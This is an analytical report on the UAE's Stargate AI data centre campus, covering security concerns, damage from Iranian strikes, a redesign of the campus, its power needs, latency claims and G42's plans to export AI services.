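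Another argument is practical, because American companies want more computing capacity than they can easily build at home. By September 2026 some were exploring moving part of their demand overseas, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia were competing for it, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026). CSIS had warned in early 2025 that the United States could lose its lead unless it quickly expanded its capacity or drew emerging powers to its technology.

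Opponents worry first about diversion. Chips could be smuggled out of Abu Dhabi, or a Chinese company could rent them from abroad through an innocent-looking customer, without the hardware ever moving. American operators and customer checks guard against this fairly well, and better than any promise from G42, because Oracle and OpenAI can see who is using their systems and have a lot to lose in Washington if they ignore misuse.

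Theft is a harder problem. To serve users from data centres in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to keep copies of its models' *weights* there. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Nobody can guarantee their security, though Peng told a Dubai conference in October 2024 that the UAE could "guarantee the safety and security of this technology". CSIS doubts whether ordinary commercial security will be enough against government hackers as AI improves, in the United States as well as in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi carries an extra risk because the host is a foreign state with police, intelligence officers and legal authority on the spot.

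The last objection is about location, which security controls can't address. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. Any computing capacity that an American company builds in the UAE is in a country that isn't a democracy. Supporters can reply that the American company still runs it, and that it might not exist if it had to wait for a site at home. This reply is persuasive for 200 MW but weaker for 5 GW, because American companies would come to rely on the site and Abu Dhabi's ability to cut the power would start to matter.

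### The war reaches the data centres

Neither side in the argument about location had emphasised the risk of military attack before early 2026, when the United States and Israel carried out airstrikes on Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

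Salesforce, the American business software company, kept two backup sites in the UAE. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said "both of those data centers were destroyed" on the first day of the war. Salesforce recovered what it could and opened another backup site outside the country. Both UAE sites ran through Amazon, so they were probably in the two data centres that Reuters counted, in which case adding the reports together would exaggerate the damage.

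The accounts differ slightly on when Amazon's buildings were damaged. Reuters says the war began in February and the damage happened in March. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, also dates the damage to March, but Benioff's "first day" would put it in February. Al Olama said he had been due to fly to Ecuador on 28 February, which suggests the fighting started around then. If so, the accounts are probably only a day or so apart, and strikes overnight into 1 March would fit them all.

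In September, six months after the strikes, AWS said it still could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its UAE zones, Stan reported. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, so that a single fire or power cut can't disable two zones. That design offers much less protection against an enemy who targets both.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, which noted that it had not been public. The partnership that brings the UAE its chips also adds to the danger, because a computing campus run by American companies beside an American base is an obvious target for Iranian threats.

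### The redesign

On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus. Six people spoke to the agency anonymously, among them an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of the six said the single 10-square-mile campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

Officials were also considering putting some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, two emirates in the north and east, have mountain ranges. The redesign includes air defences to intercept and jam drones and missiles. It was also likely to include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

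G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that its specifics were "subject to continuous review". The two accounts partly agree, because Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue on its existing site with some added protection, and the large changes concerned the rest. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) had reported that month that construction continued through the war, after the companies took measures to protect workers. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and the timetable.

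Four days later, Al Olama came close to confirming the change of direction. At Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, he told Benioff that data centres had become critical infrastructure and a target. He said the UAE would change its requirements for them and stop promoting where they are.

Secrecy will help only a little. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that the group often works out a site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Anyone can buy such images, so Iran can do the same, at least for buildings above ground.

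Dispersal should help more, because one successful attack would destroy less. But Salesforce lost both of its UAE sites and chose a replacement abroad. In such a small country, spreading out the campus protects it from an isolated missile strike but not from a sustained campaign. It also means more places to guard, duplicate power and cooling systems, and more buildings for American officials to inspect. Air defences may therefore matter more than how the sites are spread out. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long sold themselves as safe havens.

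### Was the first phase running?

There is no good evidence that the first 200 MW was running by early December 2026. Al Mubarak's third-quarter target had passed. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the phase as expected to operate that year. On 17 November, a press release published by IT Business Net as *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) said it was "supposed to be live this year".

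Epoch's entry, updated on 23 November, lists the site as under construction with no operating capacity. It projects 200 MW for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. Those projections deserve some caution because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, before the war. That image shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others.

G42 and its partners would normally want to announce an opening, so their silence suggests the site was not yet running. After Iran's threats, however, they might prefer to open it quietly.

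The table compares the site with the five largest American ones, using Epoch AI's estimates from the end of November. The estimates cover the electricity available to the computing equipment but not to cooling, and Epoch expects most of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

| Site | Company | Operating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
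| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW |
| Stargate UAE | G42, for OpenAI | 0 MW, with 200 MW due |

Stargate UAE's first phase will open with about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI already uses at Abilene and a sixth of Colossus 2's. The complete site would be among the largest operating today, but Epoch expects Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to reach 2,263 MW by 2028.

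The full 5 GW would equal about a third of the combined capacity now operating at the 99 data centres that Epoch covers. The May 2025 announcements gave no date for the other 4 GW. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chip companies about joining the campus, according to Semafor.

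## Selling AI services abroad

In October 2026, Peng Xiao spoke of exporting intelligence rather than energy. He meant using Emirati gas, nuclear and solar power to produce tokens on the campus and selling them abroad. This is his own ambition, since the government has set no official target for replacing energy exports with AI exports, as EconoTimes pointed out.

Xiao had been working towards the idea for almost two years. At Davos in January 2025 he spoke of building an "intelligence grid" alongside the electricity grid, according to GZERO Media's *We're on path to building an intelligence grid, says Peng Xiao*. A G42 spokesperson later described the grid to Zawya as an always-on utility. G42's subsidiaries would supply it, with Khazna providing the data centres, Core42 the cloud services and Inception the models. By October 2025 Xiao was promising a "superhighway of intelligence tokens"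 between nations, according to Dayanand's *Sam Altman and Peng Xiao say the real AI divide is about*.

Altman, on stage with him, predicted that the cost of intelligence would "converge to the cost of energy". Xiao made the same prediction in Dubai on 7 December 2026, according to Al Bayan. Much of his case depends on this prediction, because if energy were the main cost of AI, countries with cheap energy could sell the cheapest AI.

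### Enough electricity, at a price

The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used about 3 TWh, according to estimates by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). That is an average of about 20 GW across the country. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says the full 5 GW campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of current demand, which matches the 44 TWh that 5 GW would use running all year. IT Business Net's figure is higher, at 52 TWh or 30%, because it adds electricity for cooling and other overheads. No data centre runs at full capacity all year, so a quarter is a reasonable figure to use.

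The four reactors at Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, already supply homes and businesses with about as much electricity as the campus would use, so the UAE would need the equivalent of a second Barakah. Solar power is cheap there, but Abu Dhabi still needs electricity for air conditioning on August nights. Masdar, the state renewable energy company, is building a plant that needs 5.2 GW of solar panels and a very large set of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock.

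Gas can fill the gap, but the UAE has long imported some of its gas by pipeline from Qatar, and it can't export gas that it burns for the campus. Grid planners also need to plan for more demand. Stargate UAE alone could use up to 10 TWh a year, while Wood Mackenzie expected all the country's data centres together to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, and Abu Dhabi's power procurement company has planned around a similar figure.

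The UAE can probably build all this, perhaps faster than most countries. But cheap electricity helps it less than Xiao's argument suggests, because chips cost much more than electricity. Epoch AI estimated that Stargate UAE would cost $37.9 billion, or about $7.6 billion a year if G42 and its partners spread the cost over five years. Ten terawatt-hours of electricity a year, at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $0.5 billion. Free electricity would therefore reduce the combined annual cost by only about 6%.

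Abu Dhabi owns the oil it sells, whereas a token exporter has to import chips, its largest expense, mostly from Nvidia. Xiao's prediction could still come true if chips became far cheaper, but competitors could then buy them too, and tokens would sell for little more than the cost of the electricity used to produce them.

### Four billion people within reach

In January 2026, Xiao said, "From Abu Dhabi, we can serve nearly four billion people with low latency." He gave the range as Singapore to Milan (Reddy, 2026, *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*). In February he put the latency, the delay before a response arrives, at under 100 milliseconds, according to Saseendran in *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*.

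The speed of light in glass fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second, sets a lower limit on that delay. Each 100 km of distance adds at least 1 ms to a round trip. Cables follow coastlines and detour around land, so the table also gives times for a cable 40% longer than the straight-line distance.

| City | Distance from Abu Dhabi | Minimum round trip | With a 40% longer cable |
|---|---|---|---|
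| Mumbai | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 28 ms |
| Nairobi | 3,400 km | 34 ms | 48 ms |
| Milan | 4,650 km | 47 ms | 65 ms |
| London | 5,500 km | 55 ms | 77 ms |
| Singapore | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 83 ms |

Xiao's figure of 100 ms is plausible for all of these cities, not counting the time the model takes to answer. A circle around Abu Dhabi that reaches Singapore also contains well over four billion people, even without China. His newer figures are less plausible. According to Al Bayan, he claimed in December that response times were under 60 ms for more than half of Europe and under 50 ms for Singapore. A signal cannot travel through fibre from Abu Dhabi to Singapore and back in 50 ms, so he may have been quoting one-way times.

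Another version of the claim overstates how many people live near the campus. MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable* (2026) repeats the official line that roughly half the world lives within 3,200 km of it. Adding up national populations gives roughly 2.5 billion people, or 30% of the world, because that radius excludes Kolkata, Dhaka and nearly all of Europe, China and South-East Asia.

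These differences hardly matter for most AI services. A chatbot often takes a second or more to answer, and an agent may work on a piece of software for an hour, so nobody will notice another 100 ms. Delay matters more in spoken conversation, because people usually reply to each other within about a fifth of a second. Machines that must react instantly, such as cars, will mostly carry their own chips.

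Proximity to customers is a real advantage for live voice services and a small one for nearly everything else. Abu Dhabi can therefore serve Singapore well, but Texas can also serve Mumbai. A signal takes at least 140 ms to get from Texas to Mumbai and back, which is irritating in a phone call but makes no difference to a coding agent.

(Cables also break. Traffic between the Gulf and Europe relies heavily on a few routes through the Red Sea, and damage there in September 2025 slowed connections in the UAE.)

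The four billion people within reach will not necessarily become customers. Xiao said in January that demand for inference "already far outstrips supply", and in December that this would remain true even if companies stopped training new models. But some analysts expect demand for data centres to level out in the coming years, according to *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* (Bardsley, 2026). Many of the four billion are also poor. Xiao acknowledged that the difficulty in Africa is "commercialisation and near-term returns", and called G42's projects there long-term bets.

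### What 100 trillion tokens would earn

In February 2026, Xiao told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that the UAE could produce up to 100 trillion tokens a day. Kumar's *AI will be more important than electricity* makes clear that Xiao meant the full 5 GW campus, not Stargate UAE. At the pace Xiao gave in January, 200 to 500 MW a quarter, the 4.8 GW beyond the first phase would take about two and a half to six years.

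Al Olama had given a different figure in December 2025, when he said Stargate would produce 60 trillion tokens, about 60% of world production (Cabral, 2025, *UAE to produce 60 trillion AI tokens*). He gave no date and did not say whether he meant tokens per day. If he meant per day, he expected three times as many tokens from each gigawatt as Xiao did. The 60% share won't last, because world production is growing quickly. Google alone was processing about 43 trillion tokens a day that autumn.

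Xiao's number makes it possible to estimate the campus's annual sales:

| Average price per million tokens | All tokens sold | Half sold |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $36.5 billion | $18.3 billion |
| $0.10 | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion |

Actual prices vary even more. At the end of 2025, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens for text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, while the Chinese company DeepSeek charged less than 50 cents for its main model. The price of a given level of ability also tends to fall fast. The campus can't charge the higher price and still sell as many tokens, because large models need more computing for each token. Nobody outside G42 knows which models Xiao's figure was based on.

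For comparison, the UAE exported around 3 million barrels of crude oil a day before the war, worth about $77 billion a year at $70 a barrel. The best case in the table is a little under half of that, and the worst is about 2%.

Profits would compare much worse with oil's, because Abu Dhabi's oil costs only a few dollars a barrel to extract. If all 5 GW cost as much per gigawatt as Epoch's estimate for Stargate UAE, the campus would need about $38 billion a year for buildings and equipment and $2.6 billion for electricity. Even if it sold every token it could produce, it would have to charge about $1.11 per million tokens to break even. At 10 cents per million, sales would cover the electricity but little else. Better chips should lower the break-even price before the campus is finished, but they will lower it for competitors too.

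### Who gets paid

Most of the money from selling AI services abroad would go first to foreign companies such as OpenAI. If a company in Mumbai buys tokens that OpenAI produces in Abu Dhabi, it pays OpenAI. OpenAI would then pay G42 rent for the building, and for the chips too if G42 owns them. The UAE can count that rent as an export, but much of it would go to Nvidia for the chips.

Providing the site could still be a good business, especially if American companies run short of space at home. But Xiao's comparison with oil suggests sales on the scale of those in the tables above, and G42's share would be less than that.

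G42 would keep more of the price if it sold computing time directly. In July 2026, its subsidiary Core42 and the telecoms company e& began offering computing capacity in the UAE to local and foreign organisations, according to TradeArabia's *e& UAE and Core42 partner to deliver sovereign AI infrastructure at scale*. This service is probably the closest so far to the export business Xiao describes. Neither company said when announcing it that it would match the scale of the oil industry.

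### The foreign customers so far

G42's announcement of the campus named no overseas customers and gave no forecast of export revenue, EconoTimes noted. G42 does have a growing list of foreign agreements, most of them preliminary:

- In Vietnam, G42 signed a framework agreement in February 2026 with the technology company FPT and the Viet Thai Group. G42 (2026) said a $1 billion commitment backed the plan for AI and cloud infrastructure.
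- In Greece, G42 and five of its companies signed memorandums with the government and local partners in October, according to Yovchev (2026), in *G42 in Greece*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece*, describes them as initial agreements.
- In Italy, Core42 signed a memorandum with Assolombarda, an association representing 7,158 industrial companies. It promises to share expertise with them (The Datatech Times' *Core42 and Assolombarda sign MoU on sovereign AI for Lombardy firms* (2026)), which doesn't make them customers.
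- In Spain, the bank Santander agreed to explore AI projects with G42, including savings advice for its customers (Zawya's *G42, Banco Santander Sign MoU to explore strategic cooperation in artificial intelligence*).

The oldest of the big projects is in Kenya, where Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package in May 2024, including a geothermal-powered data centre. In January 2026 Xiao said that G42 was still making progress there "despite local challenges", in Reddy's paraphrase, but gave no opening date.

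Some of these agreements may become valuable, and a Santander contract could be worth a lot. But data centres in Kenya and Vietnam would run on local electricity. G42 would be exporting money, software and experience in building data centres, which is a respectable business but has little to do with using Emirati energy to produce tokens.

### Embassies for data

Governments are an obvious market, but many don't want their citizens' records under another country's law. G42 (2026) launched "Digital Embassies" in January 2026 to address this concern. The customer government and the government hosting the machines first agree that the customer's law will govern its data and systems. Core42 then enforces the customer's rules with technical controls called Greenshield, including checks on who may use the system, according to MENA Tech's *Group 42 unveils digital embassies, Greenshield for portable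 AI sovereignty*.

The idea has a good precedent in Estonia, which has kept backup copies of important government data in Luxembourg under a similar agreement since the late 2010s. Such an arrangement could save years for a small country without the power or money for its own data centre. At the launch, G42 mentioned discussions with partner countries but did not name them.

A treaty with Abu Dhabi can keep Emirati police away from a customer's data, but it doesn't bind the United States. G42's scheme uses Microsoft's cloud where appropriate, and American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, but an AI model generally has to work on unencrypted data. After Iran's attacks, a government would also want a second copy of its data somewhere else.

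### The agent factory

G42 also hopes to sell work done by AI agents. Xiao announced an "agent factory", which G42 is developing with Microsoft to automate the creation of agents for fields such as healthcare, education and law (Essaid, in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build ‘agent factory’ to manage self-running AI systems*). His example was an agent that helps Abu Dhabi's primary care doctors. If it works well there, G42 could sell it to a foreign health ministry for more than the price of the tokens alone.

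Xiao's target was more than one billion agents in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's G42-led $1-billion consortium to build Vietnam's AI and cloud capabilities*. The number of paying users would be a better target, because a program that sorts one person's email and a system that audits a bank could each count as one agent, and software can create either in seconds. Even if the whole campus were running, 100 trillion tokens a day would give each of a billion agents 100,000 tokens, which a busy coding agent can use in minutes.

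### Whether exports need Emirati models

The UAE has built several AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon in 2023, and it briefly ranked among the best downloadable models. G42 and MBZUAI developed Jais for Arabic. In 2025 they released K2 Think, a small model for mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning, which they built on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. MBZUAI has since trained its own base model.

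None of them now competes with the leading American models or the best downloadable ones, which are Chinese. Xiao doesn't really dispute this. He said in December that a few countries and companies develop the most advanced models, and that running models matters more than developing them for spreading their benefits. He also described an open model that MBZUAI is training on data from around the world, with half the programme's resources devoted to making it more capable and half to aligning it with human values.

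Saseendran reports that Emirati models like K2 Think would generate the campus's 100 trillion tokens a day. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI operating the first gigawatt. Foreign customers will mostly want the best model for the price, and for demanding work that will usually be an American one.

The UAE can therefore export AI services without its own models, as long as American companies keep supplying theirs. G42 could also host downloadable models from anywhere and keep all the revenue, but every other data centre could do the same, and the competition would keep prices low. Emirati models have a better chance of competing in Arabic, and in government work where the customer wants to inspect the model and keep a copy. G42 could also run them if an American company withdrew, although its customers would notice the difference.
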